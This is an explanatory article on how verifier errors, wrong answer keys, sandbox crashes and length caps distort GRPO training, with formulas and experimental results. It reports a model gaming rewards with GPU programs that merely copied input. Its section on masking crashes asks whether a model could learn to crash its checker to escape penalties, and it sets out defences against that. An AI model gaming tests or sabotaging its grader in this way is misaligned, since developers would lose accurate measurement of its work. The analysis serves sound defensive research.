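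Other answer keys are wrong. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a database query, and the verifier checks whether the query returns the same results as a stored one. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, and had to correct 372 of them (62%).

For code, the tests are usually at fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a 2026 audit of a benchmark of 500 programming problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found material flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced specific implementation details and so rejected many submissions that worked. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentions.

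The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so they probably contain more bad tests than the rest. Even so, 49 of the 138 audited problems (35.5%) had tests that were too narrow, so at least 9.8% of the whole benchmark has this flaw. Developers use SWE-bench Verified to measure models, but much training on code relies on the same kind of tests.

What a model learns from a false negative depends on whether it could have avoided the error by responding differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. A model can learn to avoid systematic errors but not random ones. If the verifier uses a literal matching rule, the model learns to write 1/3 instead of 12/36, which does little damage. If the tests are too narrow,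 it learns whatever conventions the test writer happened to follow. If the answer key is wrong, it can avoid the penalty only by giving a wrong answer.

### The advantage gap under GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much of this GRPO can tolerate. Take a single problem, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to it that are wrong. The verifier accepts correct answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, which is one minus the false negative rate, and it accepts wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FPR. Rewards are 1 or 0, so their mean and standard deviation are

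$$q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

In a large group, GRPO's formula gives correct answers an average advantage of $(\mathrm{TPR} - q)/\sigma$ and wrong ones $(\mathrm{FPR} - q)/\sigma$. Subtracting one from the other removes $q$ from the numerator:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

$J$ is Youden's index, the measure of remaining signal strength from the discussion of noise and bias.

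Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the verifier rejects 30% of the correct ones and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Then $J = 0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the gap, $J$ divided by the standard deviation, is about 1.34. A perfect verifier would give a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 2.0, so the errors reduce the gap by about a third.

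Wrongly rejecting correct answers does more harm as the model improves. When 90% of answers are correct, the gap under a perfect verifier is 3.33, because the rewards hardly vary and a rare failure stands out. Under the faulty verifier, the gap is still only 1.35, because about three quarters of the answers it rejects are correct, which makes the few real mistakes hard to pick out.

To get from the gap to a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues treat training as a smooth process with learning rate $\eta$. In the simplest version, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad,

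$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the update needs both kinds of answer to compare. The other appears because a given change in the model's internal scores moves a probability most when it is near one half. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If $J$ is zero, the share of wrong answers drifts without a trend. If $J$ is below zero, wrong answers take over. (A problem that the model never solves stays unsolved whatever $J$ is, because there is nothing to reinforce.)

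Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to mean that noise slows learning but does not change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. Their rule of thumb is that a $J$ of 0.5 requires about twice as many steps.

The equation's results are less reassuring for the late stages of training, when the slowdown keeps growing. In the worked case, where half of the answers start out wrong, training with the faulty verifier takes about 1.9 times as many steps as training with a perfect one to bring the share of wrong answers down to 10%, about 4 times as many to reach 1%, and about 11 times as many to reach 0.1%. In a training run of ordinary length, this growing slowdown may be impossible to distinguish from a ceiling on accuracy.

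Many developers penalise the policy for drifting away from the model that training started from, as measured by the KL divergence. This penalty also changes where training ends. In Rad and colleagues' own analysis, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller $J$ leaves more wrong answers at that point. "Rate, not fate" therefore describes training without a KL penalty.

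### Experiments with random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates before GRPO used them. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting, with groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. The last column of the table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

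| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The effect of training reversed at $J = 0$. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, but the model still learned something from one that rejected 70% of correct programs.

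The claim about end points has much weaker support. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they do not take a position on where the curves would settle.

The two runs with $J = 0.3$ differ because of the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues link the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster learning when there are no false negatives, and the run without false negatives did worse. The gap formula explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it gives about 1.56 for the run with false negatives and 0.68 for the run with false positives, assuming large groups. With groups of eight, the difference shrinks but does not reverse. False negatives thus do less harm than false positives while a model solves few problems, and more harm when it solves most of them.

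### The dispute over noise tolerance

Zhu and Kang reject the idea that RLVR is robust to bad marking. They dispute an experiment by Shao and colleagues, whose gains from incorrect rewards were discussed earlier. Shao and colleagues used wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key, and reported accuracy on the MATH-500 test within 5% of that from training on correct keys. If a sixth of those "wrong" keys were right, some of the gain came from training on correct answers.

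Zhu and Kang wanted an answer key that was wrong throughout, so they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic program compared the supposedly wrong answers with the list, and GPT-5 then judged those the program found to be different. The researchers found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the 12,769 problems left with wrong keys.

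Accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems than with training on correct keys. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box gave about the same result. Training on a mix of correct and wrong keys also lowered accuracy, by 1.5% when one key in ten was wrong and by steadily more as the share of wrong keys rose. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, which all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO on correct keys.

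The text-to-SQL experiment used real human errors. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 BIRD examples in their original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

More training seems unlikely to recover these losses. Zhu and Kang stopped the mathematics runs after three passes through the data because they saw no further improvement.

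Researchers on the two sides studied different kinds of error. A wrong answer key rejects the correct answer every time, whereas Rad and colleagues decided at random on each attempt whether to flip the verdict, so a correct answer that failed once could pass the next time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also adds random flips to test results in code training, and notes that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

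*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines the difference between random and systematic verifier errors. According to the paper, the belief that verifier errors only delay training rests largely on experiments with random errors. When the researchers built systematic errors into a verifier for arithmetic tasks, some only delayed training, while others made it level off too low or collapse.

### Wrong answer keys and the average J

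The theory can account for much of this if $J$ is calculated separately for each problem. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the true-positive rate is zero and $J = -\mathrm{FPR}$, where the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the model's wrong answers match the key. If they never match, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If they sometimes match, $J$ is negative and training pushes the model towards the mistake in the key.

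An average $J$ can hide problems on which the model is learning the wrong answer. Suppose half of the answer keys are wrong, and on those problems a fifth of the model's wrong answers match the key. $J$ is 1 on the problems with correct keys and −0.2 on the others, so it averages 0.4. That is above the 0.3 that was enough for learning in Rad and colleagues' runs, but the model is still learning the wrong answer on half of the problems. The equation describes one problem at a time, so applying it to an average is a mistake.

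One of Zhu and Kang's measurements fits this account well. The wrong keys were mistakes typical of the model they trained, so the model should often have matched them. It did, earning an average reward 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, and its answers became less varied.

Two other results fit the simple account less well. When every key was wrong, $J$ was zero or negative on every problem, yet the trained model did slightly better than the starting model with one attempt at each test problem, though worse with several. The improvement probably came from habits such as boxing the answer, which carried over to new problems, while the mistake in each key was specific to its problem. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as keys. The model would rarely have matched these, so $J$ would have been close to zero and accuracy should have barely changed. Instead, it fell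 6.7% to 27.8% below the starting model. The simple account leaves out two effects that could explain this: random rewards can change a policy even when they carry no information, as Chen and colleagues found, and GRPO's division by a very small standard deviation magnifies occasional accidental matches.

Wrong answer keys may harm training, or they may just leave fewer usable examples. Only 228 of the 600 BIRD examples were correct, so having fewer usable examples may explain some of the loss. A run on the correct examples alone would separate the two effects.

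### Persistent errors that the average hides

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the same kind of comparison with persistent false positives. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main tests and success criteria before collecting the data. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 tasks, with five random seeds, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward.

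On average, the extra tests made little difference to performance on held-out tasks. Models trained with them scored 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

The results looked very different at the level of individual tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts at flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% at the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups that contained any rewarded attempt, every rewarded attempt failed the extra tests, so training positively reinforced only those programs.

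The sign of $J$ may explain why errors this concentrated did so little harm when wrong answer keys did so much. If a lax set of tests accepts every correct program, $J$ equals one minus the false-positive rate, so it can fall to zero but not below. A verifier has to reject correct work to reverse the signal on a problem, which would make persistent false negatives the more dangerous error. The comparison is loose, though, because the models, tasks and lengths of training all differ, and Zhang makes no claim beyond small models and short runs.

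The study also shows how hard it is to tell which verifier is wrong. Adding a hundred tests caught wrong programs that had been rewarded, but it also failed some correct ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong, after earlier stages of the review had put the share at 68.84% and then 59.91%. Some of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow.

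Zhang ran a check before training that took little compute and predicted where the false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false positives came from 18 tasks. A developer could look for false negatives in a similar way, by sampling answers to each problem before training and giving the rejected ones to a more careful checker. If that checker keeps accepting rejected answers to a problem, the problem probably has a bad answer key or a bad test.

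### Backward and forward correction

Cai and colleagues leave the verifier alone and adjust the update. They assume that it accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at a fixed rate $\rho_1$, with $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$, which is to say that $J$ is positive. (Similar methods exist for preference labels that are wrong by mistake.)

*Backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

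$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

In the worked case, where the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, an accepted answer now earns about 1.46 and a rejected one about −0.08. Correct answers average $0.7 \times 1.46 - 0.3 \times 0.08 = 1$, and wrong ones average 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. The method requires knowing both error rates, and if $J$ is small, dividing by it makes the rewards very noisy.

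*Forward correction* requires only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and that of each rejected answer by $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average multiplier is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$ for correct answers and −0.65, which is $-J$, for wrong ones. Training therefore penalises wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalises correct ones.

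Both methods work only on average. Forward correction still gives a misattributed penalty of −0.7 to a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and the correct answers that pass make up for it.

Standard GRPO would undo either correction. When rewards are 0 or 1, each correction amounts to multiplying the reward by one constant and adding another. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which removes both constants, so the corrected and uncorrected advantages are the same. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation and use the corrected values directly in the update.

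This makes it unclear where their gains come from. Under their assumptions, the uncorrected reward already gives an expected gradient in the right direction, only shorter by a factor of $J$. Correction can change the update's size, its noise and its balance against a KL penalty, but not its expected direction. Attributing the gains to the correction itself would require a comparison with uncorrected rewards that also skip the standardisation.

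The reported gains are nevertheless large. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the false negative rate at 5% for safe answer formats and 45% for risky ones such as decimals, with a false positive rate of 20% for all formats. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose average share of correct first attempts on six mathematics tests was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. The uncorrected result is hard to reconcile with "rate, not fate", because the model got worse even though $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format.

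Zhu and Kang had less success with forward correction. Even with the true error rates, it did no better than the other algorithms on their mathematics data, half of which was wrong. On BIRD, models trained with it performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than those trained on corrected examples. When a problem's answer key is wrong, the false negative rate is 100%, which breaks the assumption that $J$ is positive. No single rate for the whole dataset can restore the sign on such a problem.

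### Appeals to a second checker

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a small language model that checks them again. If they send a fifth of the rejected answers and TinyV accepts 4, they infer about 20 false negatives and compare that with the number of answers the rule-based checker accepted. The estimate is updated as the policy changes.

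A simpler use of appeals is to reward the answers whose marks were overturned and make no other corrections. The table compares the options by their average percentage of correct first attempts on the same six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule only | Language-model judge only | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
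| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Replacing the rule with a language-model judge was the worst choice for every model, and it left Llama below its starting point. Appeals alone did worse than the uncorrected rule for three of the four models. A plausible reason is that the second checker accepts some wrong answers along with the correct ones it recovers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

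Combining appeals with forward correction did best in all four cases, beating the plain rule by about 1.4 to 2.4 points. This method uses TinyV's verdicts only to estimate how often the rule is wrong, so a single bad verdict does not lead to a reward for that answer. An appeal does not protect against a wrong answer key if the second checker relies on the same key.

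## Crashes and cut-off answers scored as failures

A training program may record a 0 when a server crashes during the check or the model hits a length limit before finishing its answer. The model then receives the penalty for a wrong answer, although the checker never reached a verdict. By contrast, a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3 has completed its check.

Faults of this kind are common when a model works through long tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can run code. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on training a coding agent, describes an audit of a sample of early attempts, about 16% of which contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. In the worst cases, a single fault left the next 40 or so observations empty, so the model got no feedback on what its commands had done. An attempt can still be scored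 correctly after a brief fault, so the share of wrongly scored attempts may have been lower than 16%.

GRPO can tolerate a fair number of random crashes. A crash that changes a correct answer's score to 0 then acts like a random false negative. If 16% of attempts crash, Youden's index is 0.84, and training slows down a little. But crashes may not be random. A server that is short of memory will fail mostly on programs that use a lot of it, so the model learns to avoid such programs, including the correct ones.

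### The repair in iCoder-27B

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of iCoder-27B, a model that writes chip designs and kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). An AI agent ran the experiments within rules the researchers had set. During reinforcement learning, the verifier compiled and ran each piece of code the model wrote.

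Compiler crashes, simulation timeouts, GPU faults, dropped requests and malformed inputs could prevent a verdict. In one set of chip-design tasks, the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design. In another, the simulator was the wrong version and lacked language features the tests needed. According to the paper, infrastructure failure "was being learned as policy failure".

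Yang and colleagues add that scoring these events as 0 penalises every affected family of tasks and makes a broken checker look like a lack of skill. Under GRPO, the penalty arises only when some attempts in a group crash and others pass. Even when there is no penalty, a task with a broken checker could be mistaken for a hard one, because iCoder's training chose tasks partly by the model's success rate.

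The first step in the repair is to let the verifier record an attempt as *unjudged*, as well as pass or fail. It keeps this record separate from the reward. A pass requires an explicit success message from the test program. An earlier version counted any run without a failure message as a success, so it rewarded runs that stopped before they finished their checks.

The training program next checks each failed run against a fixed list of system errors and retries the run only if its error is on the list. Any other failed run counts against the model. If the retry also gives no verdict, the program marks the attempt −1, a value outside the range of real rewards (0 to 1) that stands for a missing score.

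The program then *masks* the unjudged attempts, which means leaving them out of the update and out of the group's statistics. Let $m_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ has a verdict and 0 if it does not, and let $N$ be the number of attempts with a verdict. The advantages are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i r_i, \qquad A_i = m_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judged rewards alone.

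Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four pass, two fail, and two are correct but crash. The table gives the advantages under several ways of treating the crashes.

| Treatment of the two crashes | Passes | Failures | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score them 0, then drop them from the update only | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Keep the −1 marker as a reward | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
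| Give them the average score of the other six | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
| Mask them | +0.71 | −1.41 | none |
| Judge them with a working checker | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

These figures use the ordinary standard deviation. Yang and colleagues divide by $N-1$ when they calculate the variance, which makes the masked advantages about +0.65 and −1.29.

Keeping the marker as a reward would be the worst choice, since it penalises the crashed attempts five times as hard as the real failures. Filling in the average shrinks the spread of the scores, which inflates the other attempts' advantages by about 15%. Masking avoids both problems but does not recover the missing verdicts. Six of the eight attempts were right, but the masked group has only four passes out of six, so the update rewards the passes a little too much and penalises the failures too little.

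The order of the steps matters too. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate everyday apps by writing code, and they also excluded server crashes before calculating advantages. If they had masked the crashes afterwards, as in the table's second row, the false zeros would have remained in the group's mean and spread.

Finally, iCoder's repair divides the loss by the number of valid attempts. If the program masked two attempts out of eight and still divided by eight, that group's update would be a quarter smaller, and the speed of learning would depend on how many servers had crashed. A group with fewer than two valid attempts gets zero advantages. Under the rules, training should stop if too many attempts are unjudged.

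Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect of this repair. The model's average success rate over six sets of validation tasks rose from 45.8% to 54.3% between steps 20 and 160 of reinforcement learning, but they report no comparison run that scored crashes as 0. They also changed the reward rules and the length limits during the same stage, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of masking.

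Pu and colleagues report a much larger change. Before they stabilised their servers, success on test tasks levelled off at about 47%, and comparable training later reached 73–74%. The new server layer excluded crashes, but it also prevented lost attempts and repaired faulty processes. They say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from removing false zeros. The result shows that unreliable servers can lower scores as much as a poor algorithm can, but it is weak evidence for masking in particular.

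### MiMo-V2.6's penalty module

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of models with up to about a trillion parameters, describes a more general tool called the *Penalty Module*. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts at coding, office, design and cybersecurity tasks. The module inspects these attempts and handles detecting a problem separately from setting its consequence.

*Rules* detect problems, using either hand-written logic or another model as judge. They can detect infrastructure failures as well as the model's own errors, such as garbled text, repetition and calls to unavailable tools. A *strategy* then sets the consequence, such as masking the affected part, changing its advantage, or only recording that the rule fired. An early-stop strategy ends the attempt and sets its outcome reward to 0.

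iCoder's repair either keeps a whole attempt or drops it. MiMo's module can mask one turn, or one of several parallel conversations within an attempt, and keep the rest. (Its penalties for single faulty steps raise a different problem, about how to divide the blame within an attempt.) If nothing in an attempt survives, the attempt gets an advantage of zero, and if no attempt in the group survives, the program rejects the group. A zero advantage protects the crashed attempt itself. The others are only safe if its score also stays out of the group's average.

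Xiaomi's engineers also try to catch unreliable environments before training. For coding tasks with a reference solution, they run the tests eight times and require the same outcomes each time. An auditing agent then reviews four attempts at each task and flags any that look correct but failed, because a faulty environment may have caused the failure.

Some faults during training were large and obvious. GPU memory errors interrupted both main runs, a cluster of cybersecurity environments crashed during one, and the grading model became unreachable during the other. Engineers restarted training after these events. Masking is more useful for small faults, which don't stop the run and look like ordinary failures in the scores. *MiMo-V2.6* gives results only for training as a whole, so they don't show how much the module contributes.

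### Answers cut off by a length limit

Developers cap the length of a model's answers because long ones take time and memory. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap has given no final answer, so a verifier marks the attempt wrong. *DAPO* (2025), an open training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats this penalty as noise in the reward because it can punish sound reasoning just for being too long.

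Its first remedy, *overlong filtering*, masks the cut-off answers. Its second, *soft overlong punishment*, warns the model before it reaches the cap. With $|y|$ for the length of an answer, $L_{\max}$ for the cap and $L_{\text{cache}}$ for the length of the warning zone, the algorithm adds the following to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}, \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max}, \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

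In the experiments, the cap was 20,480 tokens and the warning zone was the last 4,096. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, would earn 0.5. The model can respond to a gradual penalty by finishing a little sooner, whereas a sudden penalty at the cap is the same for an answer that was nearly complete as for one that was making no progress.

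The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, and added their techniques one after another. Each score is the average percentage over 32 runs of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
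| + replacing groups that all pass or all fail | 50 |

Filtering added 6 points and soft punishment another 3. This is the most direct measurement of masking among these cases, but it covers only one model and one test. The techniques were also added in a single fixed order, and filtering might have added less if it had come later.

*VL Norm* (2025) tested DAPO with each of the two length remedies on CountDown, a number puzzle, using a model with 3 billion parameters, and found that neither helped. Filtering produced the longest answers, which the paper attributes to overlong answers going unpenalised once they are masked. Soft punishment produced the shortest answers, and the model then explored too little.

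Whether a cut-off answer deserves a penalty depends largely on what it contains. Yang and colleagues examined tens of thousands of iCoder attempts and found that the average reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest answers to 0.02 for those near the cap. The longest answers earned no full rewards and repeated fragments of reasoning or code. Such answers deserve a penalty, and masking them would wrongly excuse them. *DAPO* notes that very long answers often contain gibberish and repetition, so its filter presumably excuses some of those along with the sound reasoning it is meant to protect.

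A cap that few answers reach avoids most of the problem. In Pu and colleagues' main run, the cap cut off 0.18% of attempts on average and never more than 2.5% in a step. At that rate, it hardly matters how the program scores the cut-off attempts. Keeping the rate this low requires a model that does not ramble and enough computing power for the long answers that remain.

### Could a model learn to crash on purpose?

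Excusing crashes may encourage a model to cause them. In the worked example, a failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.41 and a masked one gets none. A model that has gone wrong halfway through a task would therefore avoid a penalty by crashing the server instead of finishing. Suppose it succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, then starts crashing the server in 40 of the other 50. Its pass rate among judged attempts rises from 50% to 83%, although it still succeeds in only 50.

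When crashes are masked, training discourages the endings that lead to a failing verdict but doesn't discourage crashes, so crashes can become more likely without the model planning them. The pressure is weaker than with an ordinary loophole, because a masked crash avoids a penalty but earns no reward. Still, models do find loopholes in training. During iCoder's training, the model submitted GPU programs that merely copied their input or handed the work to an existing library, and it earned rewards for them until the agent closed these loopholes.

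Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues report a case of a model crashing its checker to avoid a penalty, though Pu and colleagues did not log how many attempts they excluded. The nearest evidence is the CountDown result, where answers grew longest under the rule that excused overlong ones. This fits the objection, but the explanation is a guess about one small experiment. A model can also write a long answer much more easily than it can crash a server.

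A related complaint is that some crashes and timeouts are the model's own fault. A program with an infinite loop will time out even on a healthy machine. Pu and colleagues therefore score an attempt as a failure if the agent wrote such a loop, made a pathological series of requests or used up its own memory allowance. They exclude an attempt only when the server reports the fault as a server error, for instance when a process runs out of memory because of another attempt running alongside it.

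Other developers make similar distinctions. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors, and stops long tasks at a time limit. *SWE-Master* (2026), on agents that repair software, masks failures of the container (the isolated environment for each task) but handles timeouts through the final reward, which it adjusts according to why an attempt stopped. The aim is to allow long reasoning while discouraging the redundant steps that lead to a timeout.

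The effect of blaming an agent for a server fault depends on the scoring. In a second experiment, on software repair, Pu and colleagues scored a crash, a timeout or a missing patch at −0.2 and a patch that failed its tests at 0. Under that rule, an agent blamed for a server fault scores lower than one that submits a wrong patch.

iCoder's closed list is one defence against abuse. Only errors that arrive through a trusted control channel can make an attempt unjudged, so the model cannot earn an excuse by printing a fake error message. The verifier also runs each GPU program in a fresh process, and runs chip designs under limits on time, memory and files. These measures establish who reported an error, which is not quite the same as who caused it. A program could in principle provoke a genuine GPU fault that the trusted channel then reports. Pu and colleagues concede this for their own system,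 where the agent can run any code it likes and so can cause every kind of failure that the servers can. They call their attribution a heuristic and know of no way to make it exact.

Retries help with temporary faults but not with code that crashes the checker every time. Under iCoder's rule, such code fails the retry too and is masked. A second crash should count as evidence against the code, at least if other attempts at the same problem run normally on the same servers. If they all crash, the checker is more likely to be at fault. A developer could use that comparison to decide whether to mask the attempt or score it 0. This approach suits a model that submits a finished program, since the checker can run the same program again. An agent that has changed its environment over 40 turns is harder to retry, because a fresh attempt would go differently.

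Developers can also monitor what they mask. iCoder's rules call for a halt when the overall rate of unjudged attempts is excessive, and MiMo's module can record how often each rule fires. But totals may not reveal that a model has learned to crash only when it is about to fail. To detect that, a developer would have to compare masked attempts with others from the same stage of training and check whether the masked ones increasingly contain particular commands or come from tasks the model usually fails. None of these projects reports such a comparison.

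Pu and colleagues mention a more demanding test that they did not run, which is to repeat the training with every excluded attempt scored as a failure. If the result barely changed, the exclusions could not have mattered much in either direction. An easier test would be to save the masked programs and run them later on working servers. If they passed about as often as the programs that were scored, the crashes were probably bad luck. A much lower pass rate would suggest that the mask was removing the model's own failures. Attempts wrongly scored as 0 can't be checked this way, because the log doesn't distinguish them from real failures. That is a good reason to mask doubtful crashes, as long as someone checks what the mask removes.

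## One mistake charged to every later step

Masking protects a model from being penalised for faults outside it. Other attempts fail because the model itself made a mistake, and the penalty then falls on all of its steps, including the unrelated ones. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop assistant that has to say whether a customer can get a refund to the original payment method. The model correctly looks up the order and the refund policy. The results show that the customer has opened the item and that opened items qualify only for store credit, but the model answers yes anyway. If the attempt scores badly, GRPO discourages the two lookups as strongly as the wrong answer. The model deserves a penalty, but the part that falls on the lookups is misattributed.

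### Sound steps in failed attempts

Failed attempts often begin with correct steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average these correct openings made up 34% of the steps. The researchers also had the model continue failed attempts at 30 competition problems from the last correct step. On eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation reached the right answer. However, the model got 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 more tries per problem, and 1,024 fresh attempts might also have solved some of the eight.

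Penalising a sound step does not necessarily do damage, because the same step also occurs in successful attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. All four successes and three of the four failures open with a good search, and the fourth failure opens with a bad one. If each step gets an advantage of +1 in a success and −1 in a failure, the good search is reinforced four times and penalised three times, while the bad search is penalised once. The policy still moves towards the good search, despite the three misattributed penalties. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such coarse credit as unbiased but typically high in variance. On this view, the misattributed penalties are noise that averages out over more attempts.

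However, the average reflects how well the model currently continues from a step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) gives an example of a group with a mean reward of 0.42, in which the attempts that share one opening average 0.33. The update makes that opening less likely, even though one of those attempts earned the highest reward in the group. The opening may be excellent, and its average may be low only because the model continues from it badly.

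The averaging argument also assumes that each push affects only one action. In a neural network, all actions share the same parameters, so a push against a wrong answer can also lower the probability of a similar right one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found this in mathematics training with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that contributed most to this effect improved the results.

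Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the harm most directly, in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine, and counted the first search of a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. By training step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct search. The probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second, and the fall accelerated after step 120. The model began to write nonsense, and training collapsed.

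In a separate test, Deng and colleagues took questions with both right and wrong attempts, reset the model before each question, applied a single GRPO update, and measured how the probability of the right attempts changed. Between steps 120 and 140 of training, that probability fell for more than half of the questions. Their repair adds a penalty whenever an action loses probability, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it raised scores by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one, relative to plain GRPO. The repair is practical because it does not require information about which steps were sound, but for the same reason the gains do not show how much harm came from penalising correct searches. Deng and colleagues also name a second cause, which is that search results are unlike the model's own text and make its predictions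 of the next token less certain.

*Gradient Coupling* (2025) describes a similar puzzle about flawed steps that are rewarded because the attempt succeeded. Such steps are often more common in failed attempts, so the total feedback should discourage them. Yet the model became more confident in some pointless repetitions as training went on.

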